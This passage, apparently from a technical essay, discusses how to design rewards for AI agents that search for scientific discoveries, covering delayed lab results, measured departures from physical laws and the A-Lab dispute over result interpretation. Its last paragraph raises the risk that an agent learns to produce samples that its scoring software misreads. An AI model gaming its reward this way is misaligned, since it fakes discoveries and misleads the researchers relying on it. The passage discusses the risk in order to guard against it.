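If a laboratory takes a week to return a result, the agent may have trained on the provisional reward thousands of times by then. When the result arrives, the program should find the original record, correct its reward and train the agent on it again. Simply subtracting points at that moment would punish whatever the agent happens to be doing. Before the result arrives, the provisional reward can guide exploration but should not count as evidence of a discovery.

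Ma and Zhao's guarantee applies only to choosing the best of several finished policies by their real returns. They leave open how to certify a single step of learning, where one error accepted as correct can affect many later decisions.

### When only a measurement can decide

Checking candidates against a reference solver rejects every departure from the solver's equations, including real ones. An agent searching for such departures would learn to avoid them if it were rewarded only when its results matched the solver's.

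An agent's reward for finding a departure from a law should depend on the difference between the measured value and the law's prediction. The agent should use the emulator only to decide where to measure. Suppose the law predicts an energy of 10, the emulator predicts 13, and the instrument is accurate to within 0.2. If the measured energy is 10.1, the agent receives no reward, because the difference is within the instrument's error. If it is 12, the agent receives a reward for a departure of 2, even though the emulator predicted a departure of 3.

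Running the solver first saves few experiments, because it can rule out only the predictions it reproduces, and the laboratory still has to measure the rest. Most of those will probably be artifacts, so the cost per discovery depends mainly on how many of them the laboratory has to test.

Measurements also need interpretation, as the A-Lab dispute showed. Repeating an experiment does not correct a mistake in how software interprets the results, because the software will probably make the same mistake again. A-Lab was already adjusting its recipes to increase the yield its software reported. A discovery agent rewarded by such software could learn to produce samples that the software misinterprets, so the check should also test whether something already known explains the data.
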